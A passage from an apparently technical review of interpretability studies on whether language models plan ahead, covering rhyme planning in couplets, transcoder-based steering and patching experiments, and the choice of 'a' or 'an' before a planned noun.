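Maar and colleagues' results suggest such a contribution. When they deleted the first line, the middle words of Qwen lines still led to the right rhyme family more often than chance. The two findings are compatible if the words are a weak cue that matters only when there is no other cue to the rhyme. Part of that cue may come from meaning rather than sound.

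The swap results give slight evidence of planning in the 8B and 14B models. Some of the 14B model's graphs also contain a feature for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". However, these features occur in only a small minority of couplets and prepare short phrases rather than whole lines.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but "seldom plan far ahead". An earlier version of the study, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, describes the couplet result in the same words. Citing this work as a reproduction of the Claude result would therefore be misleading. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing "rabbit" changed the earlier words to suit "habit". In Qwen-3, changing the rhyme also changed the earlier words, but they did not clearly suit the new rhyme any better.

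A model may gain little by learning more than this, because the last word of the first line stays available to attention throughout the second, and the model can read it when it needs a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn and that models learn it only after simpler ways of reducing training error run out. A model of limited size may learn to plan in common situations but not in couplets.

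### Searching Gemma-2-2B for a planned word

Nainani and colleagues worked with a smaller model, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, and looked for features that represent a specific future word. The difficulty is the number of candidates. The model has 26 layers, and the sparse autoencoder for each layer has 16,384 features. Over 100 tokens, that makes about 43 million combinations of layer, feature and token. (The paper gives 4.2 million, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) Steering each one separately would take far too long, so they narrowed the search in stages:

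1. For each token the model writes, they find a circuit, the smallest set of features that preserves at least 60% of the model's prediction when they set all other features to zero.
2. They keep the features that meet their first criterion by promoting a word that appears later in the output. This check is known as the logit lens.
3. They group the remaining features that occur at the same layer and token and promote the same future word, about 50 to a group. They then subtract the whole group's directions from the hidden state at several strengths and let the model continue.
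4. If a group meets the second criterion, precursor influence, without the text turning to nonsense, they search backwards for the earliest feature responsible.
5. They test the remaining features for improvisation by steering just before the future word.

The first stage needs an estimate of how much each feature matters. Nainani and colleagues approximate the effect of switching off a feature with activation $a$ on the probability $m$ of the next token:

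$$\widehat{\text{effect}} = -\frac{a}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x}\right|_{x=(1-k/N)\,a}$$

The derivative measures how fast the probability changes with the feature's activation $x$. A single derivative would be accurate only if this rate were constant, so they average the derivative at ten steps between the full activation and zero.

A simplified case shows why this helps. If a score equalled the square of the activation, switching off a feature with an activation of 2 would lower the score by 4. The derivative at 2 is 4, and multiplying it by the activation gives an estimate of 8, twice the true drop. Using the average derivative over ten steps instead gives an estimate of 3.6.

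On four data-centre graphics cards, finding the circuits for all the study's prompts took 10 GPU-hours, and testing the groups of features by steering took about 240.

### "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit"

Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." "Habit" was also one of the two candidates that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented at the line break.

Nainani and colleagues ran their pipeline on every token before "habit" and found no feature that met both of their criteria for planning. They then examined the circuit for "habit" by hand, which contained about 26,000 features, counting a feature once for each token at which it occurred. One group of features was active on sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another on expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write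 that word, and suppressing them did not change the words leading up to it.

On this account, the sound of "grab it" and the idea of being unable to resist something together favour "habit" only when the model is about to write the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues initially expected to find this kind of circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The line fits this explanation because "crunchy" suits a carrot but doesn't lead up to "habit", and a writer who already had that word in mind would probably have chosen another adjective.

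The conclusion rests on this one couplet. Nainani and colleagues say their experiments cover several rhyming tasks, but they report results for only one and mention a single poem prompt in their limitations. They call improvisation a "working hypothesis", and one line of verse can support little more than that. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so failing to find them in one poem would not be surprising even if a model often plans.

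In the same study, the pipeline did detect planning in Gemma-2-2B on some programming tasks. Whether it would have detected a planned rhyme is less certain, because of both the features and the criteria it used.

The autoencoders cover only the outputs of MLP layers. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that attention heads carry information about the rhyme to the line break, and that replacing MLP outputs there has no effect. If Gemma-2-2B stored a rhyme similarly, autoencoders on the MLP outputs might not detect it. Nainani and colleagues also used autoencoders trained on the base model to interpret the instruction-tuned one. They cite earlier work that supports this practice but acknowledge that the two models' representations may not match exactly.

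The circuit's reported size of 26,000 features is also puzzling. According to the paper, each autoencoder allows 32 active features per token, or at most 832 across the 26 layers. The prompt and the line up to "crunchy" contain roughly two dozen tokens, so only about 20,000 features could be active. Extra tokens for chat formatting could make up the difference, but the circuit would then include nearly every active feature. In that case, the first stage is less likely to have discarded a planning feature, but the circuit isolates very little, and the two groups that Nainani and colleagues describe are their own selection from almost all the active features.

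The most important limit is that the criteria count a feature as planning only if suppressing it changes the next token. Suppose Gemma-2-2B had represented "habit" at the line break but used that representation only to choose the last word. Suppressing the feature would then have removed "habit" and left "A tasty treat, a crunchy" unchanged. The procedure as written would not count this as planning and would probably label it improvisation. The poem result is therefore evidence against a plan that influences the words leading up to the rhyme, but much weaker evidence against the model storing a rhyme word and using it only at the end.

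### Similar circuits under different labels

In both studies, the model selects the rhyming word late, when information about the first line's sound combines with the words it has already written. Neither study found that the model wrote a whole line to lead up to an ending chosen in advance. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen-3, for which Hanna and Ameisen examined up to 100 couplets per model and tested each part of the circuit by changing it.

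The researchers differed most clearly in what they tested at the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen changed the sound features there, which often changed the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues found sound features in Gemma-2-2B, but they steered only features that promote a particular future word.

If they had run their pipeline on Qwen-3, they would probably have concluded that it improvises too. A feature for the vowel in "stayed" mostly responds to fragments of words, so "laid" might well not be among the ten or so tokens it promotes most. The feature would then fail the logit-lens filter and never reach the steering stage, even though it helps determine the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen count such a feature as forward planning because they treat the sound of the rhyme as the planned concept.

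Gemma-2-2B might also pass Hanna and Ameisen's test. Maar and colleagues could change its rhyme by steering at the last word, although they did not identify specific features. To compare the models directly, researchers could take the "/et/" features that Nainani and colleagues found, replace them at "it" with features for another sound, and count how often the rhyme changes to match. Running this experiment on more than one couplet could show whether Gemma-2-2B retrieves its rhymes in the same way as Qwen-3.

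## Repeating the Claude steering test with open cross-layer transcoders

The clearest evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from a test in which Lindsey and colleagues steered the model at one token after another. They could change the rhyme only by steering at the line break. Jacopin repeated this test on open-weight models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) that other groups had published. In April 2026 he reported that the result replicated, but by September, after correcting that paper and running many more tests, he reported only a partial replication. As in Claude, steering changed the rhyme at only one token, but that token was the one just before the rhyming word, not the line break.

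### The April result and its correction

The April paper covered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each prompt was a four-line poem without its final word. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, And found a hidden passage", so the missing word should rhyme with "about". Jacopin steered at one token at a time, suppressing features for the poem's own rhyme and injecting a feature for a word with a different rhyme. When he injected "around" at the final token of the Gemma prompt, the probability of "around" as the next word rose from almost zero to 0.457. In Llama, the probability of "that" reached 0.777. Steering at other tokens had almost no effect, and he described the final token as the planning site.

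Before this he had tried six other methods on Gemma, including average activation differences and activation patching, and none had produced the intended word. He concluded that methods working on the residual stream could not detect planning, whereas CLT steering could. But the comparison was uneven. Four of the six methods also injected CLT features, selected in other ways. He counted those methods as successful only if the intended word became the most probable one, but counted the final method as successful if the word's probability rose at all.

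He also compared his results with the 70% success rate that Lindsey and colleagues reported, which is how often Claude 3.5 Haiku ended a line with an injected word. His sweeps measured a different quantity, how often the largest effect occurred at the final token. This ranged from 62% to 85% of cases, depending on the transcoder.

Jacopin claimed more broadly that transformers commit to a decision in early layers and never correct it in later ones, a pattern he called prolepsis. To test this, he steered Gemma toward "around" and then injected "back" in the last three layers, at up to twice the strength. "Around" remained far more probable. However, Jacopin had imposed the first choice, and the "around" feature was still acting in the same three layers. The test therefore compares two injected features and provides little evidence about whether the model could revise a choice of its own.

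In a July revision he conceded that the final prompt token is not the position Lindsey and colleagues had identified. He also corrected an error in his feature measurements: his code had given the CLT the hidden state after each MLP instead of the one before it. He confirmed the mistake by checking how well the CLT reproduced the MLP's output. With the correct input, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.945 (1 would mean the same direction) at layer 25. With the wrong input, the CLT's reconstruction was less accurate than a prediction of zero.

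The three Gemma rhyme features that he had reported as active at the final token, at levels of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, were actually inactive. The steering results still hold, because steering uses only the directions that features write to. But he no longer had evidence that the model itself used those features at that token.

### Choosing features by the words they promote

Lindsey and colleagues had found their features by tracing a graph back from "rabbit". For the September tests, Jacopin worked from the features instead:

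1. He compared the direction each feature writes to with every token in the vocabulary, and kept the features that mainly promote an English word.
2. He looked up those words in a pronouncing dictionary and grouped the features by rhyme.
3. For each poem, he suppressed the features for its own rhyme and injected one from another group.

This gave him 287 usable features for Gemma's smaller CLT and 79 for Llama's. By design, the search favours features that make the model write a word immediately. These features are probably more like the "say 'rabbit'" features that act at the end of the line in Claude 3.5 Haiku than the "rabbit" features at the line break. Jacopin acknowledges that he could steer with every feature on his list and still miss a plan stored in features of another kind.

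Jacopin writes that he worked this way because no tool could produce attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. This seems mistaken. According to its documentation, the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues supports the Gemma and Llama CLTs he used, and can run Gemma 2 2B on a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory, one less than his has. *Circuit Tracing with the Qwen3 Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by BluelightAI, which made the Qwen3 CLTs, describes a graph of how Qwen3-1.7B identifies who was US president in 2010. Neither source covers rhyme, but a search that starts from the rhyming word looks feasible on the same models.

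### The position sweep

Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. In each, he steered at every token of one poem at eight strengths from 0.5 to 100, and recorded the probability that the next word would be the injected one. At strength $s$, the change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta^{\ell} = s\,w_{\text{inj}}^{\ell} - \sum_{i}(s + a_i)\,w_i^{\ell}$$

Here $w_{\text{inj}}$ is the direction the injected feature writes to, and $w_i$ and $a_i$ are the directions and activations of the suppressed features. The factor is $s + a_i$ because Jacopin sets each suppressed feature to $-s$, whatever its activation was.

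| Model | CLT features | Rhyme of the poem | Probability before steering | Highest probability with steering | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | "-out" | 1 in 21 million | 48% | 10 million × |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | "-ee" | 1 in 900,000 | 85% | 806,000 × |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | "-ation" | 1 in 3.7 million | 0.9% | 33,860 × |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | "-teen" | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 220,000 | 157 × |
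| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | "-teen" | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 560,000 | 16.4 × |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | "-ation" | 1 in 3.7 million | 1 in 670,000 | 5.4 × |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | "-ation" | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 3.8 × |

The effect peaked at the final token in six combinations and one token earlier in the other. Steering at the line breaks never changed the injected word's probability from its baseline. Only the first two combinations made the word likely enough to change what the model would usually write.

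Jacopin also reanalysed 444 earlier sweeps on Gemma and Llama, each pairing a poem with a different injected word. In 247 of them, the largest effect was more than ten times the typical level across the prompt, and it always occurred at the final token. In 29 sweeps the effect was largest at a line break, but these sweeps were essentially flat, with a maximum no more than 2.6 times the typical level. The 444 sweeps cover many words but only four poems per CLT.

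The sweeps therefore support Jacopin's claim that steering works at a single position, but not his claim that this position is the line break. These prompts stop just before the rhyming word, so the first result alone is compatible with improvisation.

### Random features and inactive ones

A reviewer of an earlier version pointed out that the sweep might only locate the token where steering is strongest. Jacopin tested this on the three combinations with the largest effects by replacing the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer, and then with ten random directions of the same length.

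The random features also usually had their largest effect at the final token. At that token, all ten in Gemma, nine in Llama and six in Qwen3 raised the probability of the word they most promote. So the location of the peak mostly comes from steering in general, while its size depends more on which feature is steered. With random features, the promoted word's probability reached at most 0.0004% in Gemma and 0.3% in Llama, compared with 48% and 85% with the chosen features. In Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen feature's effect was only four times that of the best random one, which is too little to show that the particular feature mattered.

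Distance from the output doesn't fully explain why steering works best at the final token. One Gemma feature starts writing at layer 16 of 26, which leaves nine layers in which attention could carry its effect forward from an earlier token, but it still worked best at the final one. Jacopin also ran the procedure on versions of Gemma with random or shuffled weights, and the large peak disappeared.

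Another check changes how to interpret the suppression half of the experiment. In all seven combinations, the suppressed features were already inactive at the final token. With $a_i = 0$, the change becomes

$$\Delta^{\ell} = s\left(w_{\text{inj}}^{\ell} - \sum_i w_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Setting an inactive feature to $-s$ adds a second push, away from the old rhyme, rather than removing anything from the model's computation. So at the position where steering worked, none of Jacopin's combinations repeats the Claude test of suppressing an active "rabbit" feature.

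### Looking for rhyme features at the line break

Jacopin checked whether the models had any features for the coming rhyme at the line break. He examined every feature active there, at two tokens in the middle of lines, and at the final token. He called a feature plan-like if the 20 tokens it promoted most included at least two words from the rhyme group, or if its direction was close enough to that of the target word.

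In Gemma, none of the features active at line breaks were plan-like, compared with 0.28% at mid-line tokens. In Llama, the shares were 1.02% at line breaks and 2.06% at mid-line tokens. Jacopin writes that the line-break share never exceeded the mid-line share, but his table shows it slightly higher in three of the Qwen3 combinations, by up to 0.07 percentage points. Such small differences are not evidence of a plan. The Gemma comparison is also less informative than it looks, because only a few hundred features were active at each token, so 0.28% is one or two features.

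The count covers one poem per combination and includes only features that promote rhyme words directly. It could miss a feature for a rhyme's sound, or one that represents a planned word but affects the output through several later steps. CLTs are trained to imitate MLPs, so if attention copied the rhyme to the line break and the MLPs there didn't use it, a CLT might have no feature for the rhyme.

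In Qwen3-1.7B, two features for the poem's own rhyme were active at line breaks. Suppressing them there didn't make the injected word more likely. But the sweep measured only the injected word's probability, so it can't show whether the original rhyme became less likely, as one would expect if the features were part of a plan.

### Steering while the model writes a whole line

In the position sweeps, only one word of the poem was missing, so the models had almost nothing to plan. Jacopin then cut each poem off after the third line, steered at the line break, and had the model write the whole fourth line. This is close to the set-up of the Claude experiment. He tested Llama, Gemma with two CLTs, and Qwen3-0.6B with the 16,000-feature CLT. In total he sampled 8,640 lines, split equally between no steering, suppression only, injection only, and both together.

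Steering at the line break strongly affected the first word of the next line. In Gemma with the smaller CLT, suppression and injection together made the line open with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without steering. Llama opened with the injected "that" in 470 of 540. Steering did not control the rest of the line. A typical Gemma line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word but still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

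In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, injecting "green" at the line break put the word at the end of the line. The difference could come from the models, but it could equally come from the features, since Jacopin selected ones that promote a word at the next token. Such a feature would make "around" the first word whether or not the model plans its rhymes, and the model would then be less likely to end the line with it.

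The second Gemma CLT partly addresses this problem. Its 2.5 million features include separate ones for individual words. Injecting "can" put the word at the start of 366 of 720 lines, but none of the 720 ended in a rhyme for it. In another 350 lines, "can" didn't appear at all, so earlier use of the word can't explain the missing rhyme there. This is better evidence that the line break did not control the rhyme, though Jacopin chose these features in the same way. Words like "can" and "that" are also awkward endings for a line of verse, unlike "green" or "rabbit".

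The steered lines remained varied, so the null result didn't occur simply because steering broke the models. In Gemma with the smaller CLT, the share of lines that used a word three or more times rose from 2.6% to 3.5%, a difference well within chance. However, the average line shortened from 7.4 to 6.1 words.

Jacopin calculates that he would have detected new rhymes if they had appeared in at least 1.3% to 6.1% of lines, depending on the combination. An earlier version of the experiment, with 20 lines from one poem, could have missed any rate below 40%. He calculated the new thresholds as if all lines were independent, but the lines come from at most four poems per model, and only one for Qwen3, so the true thresholds are probably higher. They would still be far below the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues reported.

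### How the success rate could have misled

Steering appeared to shift the rhyme in one case, by Jacopin's original measure. Gemma with the smaller CLT ended 38 of 720 steered lines in the rhyme group of "around", compared with 21 without steering, a difference that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Taken at face value, this difference suggests a weak plan at the line break.

The measure counts any line whose last word is in the injected rhyme group. Steering had placed "around" at the start of nearly every line, and a line that opens with "around" may end by repeating it. Jacopin recounted the lines under stricter definitions:

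| Lines that count as having the new rhyme | No steering | Suppression and injection |
|---|---|---|
| All that end in the injected rhyme group | 21 | 38 |
| Those whose last word isn't "around" | 17 | 23 |
| Those without "around" before the last word | 20 | 4 |
| As in the row above, with at least four different words and none used three times | 20 | 0 |
| As above, but with at least five different words and none used twice | 15 | 0 |
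| Those without "around" anywhere | 17 | 0 |

Excluding lines that end in "around" removes the evidence of an effect, because a difference like 17 against 23 would arise by chance about 42% of the time.

The counts don't support Jacopin's reading of the lower rows as a reversal, in which steering removes rhymes that the model would otherwise have produced. "Around" appears in 703 of the 720 steered lines, so only 17 could meet the last definition. Without steering, about one line in 42 meets it. At that rate, 17 lines would yield 0.4 on average, so a count of zero is to be expected. The recount is good reason to dismiss the apparent rise, but it doesn't show a fall.

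He acknowledges that he planned the recount only after seeing the data. He recommends a similar check for any steering study in which the injected word can meet the success criterion by itself.

### Patching Gemma 2 2B without a transcoder

Unlike all these tests, activation patching does not depend on having chosen the right features. Jacopin used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third, which set a different rhyme. At the line break after the third line of one poem, he replaced Gemma 2 2B's states in every layer with those from the same place in the other poem. The model then wrote the fourth line.

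With patching, the new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without it. A gap that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Patching one layer at a time produced the other poem's rhyme in 10 samples. Patching did not make the poem's own rhyme less common. It appeared in 384 lines, compared with 357 without patching.

Gemma completed its own rhyme in only 28% of unpatched lines, so even a perfect patch would probably have fallen well short of 1,260. That rate would give about 350 lines, and the 11 lines are about 3% of that, so the weak rhyming doesn't explain the result.

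The states at the line break differed between the two poems, with a cosine similarity of 0.925, so they contained some information about the last word. The patch also had a small effect on the start of the new line. With the patch, the line opened with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without it. The information at the line break in Gemma 2 2B could therefore affect the next word, but it hardly ever affected the rhyme.

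Jacopin checked that replacing a state with itself changed nothing, and that patching from a poem with the same rhyme had no clear effect on rhyming. He doesn't report patching the last word of the third line, which would have shown how readily patching changes this model's rhyme. That word remained in place, as in Ma and Rui's experiments, so the test shows only that patching the line break didn't override it.

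He could run the test on only one model because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed on these poems in at most 8% of lines. The 1,260 samples come from seven poem pairings. Ma and Rui found similarly little effect at the line break in the smaller Gemma-3 models, which makes the null result more credible.

### Strength, feature and transcoder

The experimenter's choices strongly affected the results. Steering worked best at a strength of 25 in Gemma and Llama, but at 5 in Qwen3-1.7B and at 1 in Qwen3-0.6B on the "-teen" poem, where any increase made steering less effective. If Jacopin had kept the strength of 10 he used in April, he would have understated several effects.

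The choice of feature mattered even more. On the "-ation" poem, Qwen3-0.6B with the 16,000-feature CLT showed an increase of 3.5 times. When Jacopin replaced the leading feature of the rhyme group with the one closest to the target word, "myself", the increase rose to 33,860 times. On the "-teen" poems, the broader feature worked better by a factor of three, so no simple rule for choosing a feature would have been best in both cases.

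Suppression ranged from almost unnecessary to essential, depending on the model and poem. Without it, steering Qwen3-0.6B kept 96% of its effect on the "-teen" poem and a third on the "-ation" poem, while steering Qwen3-1.7B kept about 7% on the "-teen" poem.

Jacopin separately compared per-layer transcoders with the CLT on Llama. The injected word's probability rose by 0.986 with the per-layer transcoders and by almost nothing with the CLT. But he had ranked the CLT's features by their effect in their own layer, although they also write to later layers. When he ranked them by their strongest effect in any layer, the CLT raised the probability by about 0.9.

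Jacopin argues that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder, not the model, because the effect was large with both CLTs from one maker and small with most of those from BluelightAI. His data can't show whether the transcoder or the model is responsible. He used the first maker's CLTs only on Gemma and Llama, and BluelightAI's only on Qwen3, so the Qwen3 models themselves might be harder to steer. He compared two CLTs on the same model only once, with Qwen3-0.6B on the "-ation" poem, and got increases of 33,860 times and 5.4 times. But he also had to inject a different feature with each CLT, and he had already found that changing the feature could make that large a difference.

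Transcoder quality could still be part of the explanation. According to the review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, poorly tuned training can leave a transcoder with many features that never activate. The two makers' transcoders also use different activation functions, but the review found that both kinds work well, so that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude.

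### Why large ratios can describe tiny effects

An increase of 157 times sounds dramatic, but in this case it left the injected word with a probability of 1 in 220,000. If steering adds $\delta$ to one word's logit, or score, and leaves the others unchanged, the word's probability goes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

When $p$ is tiny, this is almost exactly $p\,e^{\delta}$, so the ratio depends only on $\delta$. Adding 5.06 multiplies the probability of any very rare word by about 157, but it only raises a word that starts at 50% to 99.4%, slightly less than double. To bring the rare word in the Qwen3 example up to 50%, steering would have to add about 17.4.

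Random steering can also produce large ratios. Many random features and directions made common words such as "that" 10 to 200 times more likely, though their probability never exceeded 0.007%. Jacopin had set a limit of 10 times for these controls before running them, and only Gemma stayed within it. He reports that he then replaced it with a limit on the absolute probability. The new limit makes more sense, but he chose it after seeing the results.

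His comparison of model sizes also relies on ratios. On both rhymes, steering raised the injected word's probability by a larger factor in Qwen3-0.6B than in Qwen3-1.7B (157 against 16.4, and 5.4 against 3.8). He takes this as a sign that the effect doesn't grow steadily with size. But all four final probabilities are below 1 in 200,000, and the features differ between the models, so the comparison provides very little evidence about planning.

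### A single author and small models

Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times the size of his models, and says his results have no bearing on whether Haiku plans. His models also often failed to rhyme, which limited the number of poems he could use. They rhymed in at most 78% of cases on prompts he had selected for the purpose, and in as few as 1% when he tried to force an unusual rhyme. An earlier version of the September paper concluded that the models improvise. After criticism from reviewers, he now says only that he did not recover a plan at the line break.

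Jacopin is the sole author of both papers and wrote their software, with help from Anthropic's Claude Code on the analysis scripts. He has published the code and data. He also compared his CLT implementation with circuit-tracer, and all 90 features he checked matched, but that check did not catch the error behind the July correction. He discloses that his code once measured "self" instead of "myself", and that some baseline probabilities in his older Gemma sweeps were wrong by a factor of about 50.

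Some headline figures have also changed. In March 2026, the documentation for Jacopin's software library, *candle-mi*, gave a probability of 0.98 for "that" in the Llama demonstration. By July, it gave 0.69 and still described the demonstration as a replication of the Claude result. Jacopin says changes in the underlying software caused a fall from 0.777 to 0.687, with the model's weights unchanged.

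## Planning over short distances in articles, verbs and code

To write "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes the word that requires it. Some open-weight models pass causal tests for planning over distances this short, even though they show little or no sign of planning in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen found the clearest case in Qwen-3 14B, which represents "accountant" before it chooses the article.

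### From "accountant" to "an"

The prompt is "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The first sentence only shows the model what kind of answer to give. Qwen-3 14B continues with "an", and its attribution graph explains the choice as follows:

1. Features for accountants and accounting are active at the final "is".
2. They activate features that promote the beginning of the word, "acc".
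3. These activate "say a/an" features, which promote the right article.
4. The model writes "an", with "accountant" still to come.

The accountant features seem to represent the word in any context, as the "green" feature did in the Claude study.

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and everyday things, 105 of which call for "an". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they report recall for each article separately. Recall for "an" is the share of the 105 cases in which the model predicts "an". All five models had recall above 80% for "a", but their recall for "an" varied widely.

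| Qwen-3 model | Recall of "an" | Active features for the planned word when "an" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Zero, because they always predict "a" | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | In between, rising with size | Many when the model answers correctly, far fewer when it doesn't |
| 14B | Above 80% | Many, with slightly fewer when the model is wrong |

The smaller models don't fail simply because they can't produce the intended noun. Models generally produced it more than 60% of the time when given the right article, but even the best did so only 30% to 40% of the time when given the wrong one. The article therefore strongly affects which noun follows.

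### Removing and boosting the planned word

To test the circuit, Hanna and Ameisen selected features that were active at "is" and related to the planned word. A feature counted as related if it promoted the word or its beginning, or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. They set these features to zero where the model's article was right and multiplied them by five where it was wrong.

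Setting the features to zero made the right article less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, but almost only when the right article was "an". Boosting worked in the 4B, 8B and 14B models. Boosting random features did not help, but removing random features occasionally did some harm.

The lack of effect on "a" suggests that a model needs the planned word mainly to override its default. Qwen-3 14B may therefore write "a biologist" without relying much on its representation of "biologist".

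These tests measured the article, but forward planning also requires the representation to cause the noun. Hanna and Ameisen found separate evidence of this when they boosted the same kind of features in fragments from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and the models often went on to write the planned word.

A simpler explanation of the article results would involve no intermediate step. The direction an accountant feature writes to might overlap with the model's output direction for "an". If some other mechanism promoted both articles whenever a noun was due, this overlap could be enough to favour "an". Ignoring the final scaling of the hidden state, multiplying the features by five would then directly change the score of "an" relative to "a" by

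$$4\sum_i a_i\,w_i\cdot(u_{\text{an}}-u_{\text{a}})$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's original activation, $w_i$ is the direction it writes to, and $u_{\text{an}}$ and $u_{\text{a}}$ are the output directions for the two articles. The factor is 4 because the feature already contributes its normal amount once.

Hanna and Ameisen isolated this direct effect by changing the planning features while holding all the others at their original values. Removing the planning features then did less harm, and boosting them made the right article less likely about as often as more likely. A simple overlap between "accountant" and "an" therefore can't explain the full effect, which depends on later features such as those that promote articles.

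### Verbs, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

A second task requires the model to work out a number before choosing a verb. Given "At first there were 5 dogs. Then, 4 went away. Now, there", the model should write "is 1". The 360 examples use numbers from 1 to 9 and ten kinds of animal. Qwen-3 models with 8 billion or more parameters always chose "is" when it was correct. The 4B model chose it slightly less often than chance, and the two smallest failed.

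The small models could do the subtraction. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models instead tended to change the number to agree with the verb.

Features for the number 1 were often active before "is", and removing or boosting them had the expected effects. Planning features for larger numbers were less common, and changing them had no effect on "are". The direct effects were again weaker than the full ones, but the gap was smaller than in the article task, so the evidence for an intermediate step is not quite as strong.

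In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, as in "el pulpo" (the octopus). Across 411 examples, no model's recall of "la" exceeded 60%. Some graphs contained features for the English noun, which has no grammatical gender, but planning features were rare and changing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is too weak in Spanish. The test also had so few features to change that it could not have detected much planning.

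They also tried ten Chinese sentences in which a measure word comes between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Replacing the features for one planned noun with those for another produced the new noun's measure word in 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest. The direct effects were about half as large, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

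### Steering toward an answer in 23 models

Maar and colleagues tested the choice of article without transcoders. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote some questions that suggested one noun and others that could fit either, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" For each of ten pairs, they computed steering vectors in both directions from 13 questions per noun, using the same averaging method as for rhymes. They added the vector at one token, usually the last word of the question.

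Steering toward a noun made the models answer with it more often and shifted the article to match. For example, steering from "elephant" to "whale" should produce fewer answers with "an" and more with "a". The articles shifted as expected in all 23 models, including those with only 1 billion parameters.

The nouns themselves were harder to control. When a question strongly suggested the original noun, steering produced the target noun much less often than a question about the target would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions, especially in instruction-tuned models.

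Because the two nouns in each pair always take different articles, the experiment can't show whether the noun or the article changed first. The vector might have changed only the article, and "an" would then have made "elephant" more likely than "whale" whatever the model had planned. Steering between two nouns with the same article, such as "whale" and "shark", would help check this.

A small experiment on Gemma-3-27B partly addresses the problem. Maar and colleagues asked the model questions such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and started its answer with "Now there". Without steering, the model almost always continued correctly. When they steered it from 3 toward 1, it switched to "is" in 9.4% of cases and answered "1" in 9.0%. When they steered it from 1 toward 3, it switched to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never answered "3".

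For the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the team added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1". The vector must therefore have influenced the number other than by changing the verb, as one would expect if it represented the planned answer. But each answer had only ten test questions. If the question about the keys was one of them, it alone could account for nearly all of the 9.4%.

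### Whether "an accountant" is one stored phrase

A sceptic could argue that models store "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word split into several tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first part of that word, which hardly counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the model has to calculate the number.

The story experiment also counts against the idea that the planned-word features represent a whole stored phrase. Boosting them often produced the planned word, but rarely with "a" or "an" before it. Features for a whole phrase should have produced the article too, although some stories may have called for "the" instead.

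Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested the objection with made-up words in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first trained a classifier on token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an". The training words were all ones whose first letter matches their sound. Across the three models, the classifier was still correct on 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university". It therefore gave them a direction that represents a word's initial sound more than its spelling.

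They then created 500 artificial tokens per model and placed their embeddings at different points along this direction. The models had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a(n) [new token]". They almost always chose "a" for tokens near the consonant end and mostly chose "an" for tokens near the vowel end. The tokens had never appeared in training, so the models can't have stored phrases that contained them.

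This is strong evidence that the models apply a general rule, but not that they anticipate the noun, because the new token was already in the prompt. To test for anticipation, Kim and Lee used Wikipedia passages and trained a linear map to predict the word after an article from the hidden state $h$ just before the article. In late layers, the correct word was among the map's five most probable predictions about 90% of the time, far more often than in a control with randomly chosen tokens in place of the article.

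They also used the map to convert the initial-sound direction into a direction $s$ at the earlier position. They then changed only the part of $h$ that lies along $s$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h\cdot s)\,s + \alpha s$$

Here $s$ has length 1, and $\alpha$ is the average value of $h \cdot s$ before the opposite article. At the best layer, this switched the model's preferred article in 84% to 90% of cases. The figure was 86% in the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

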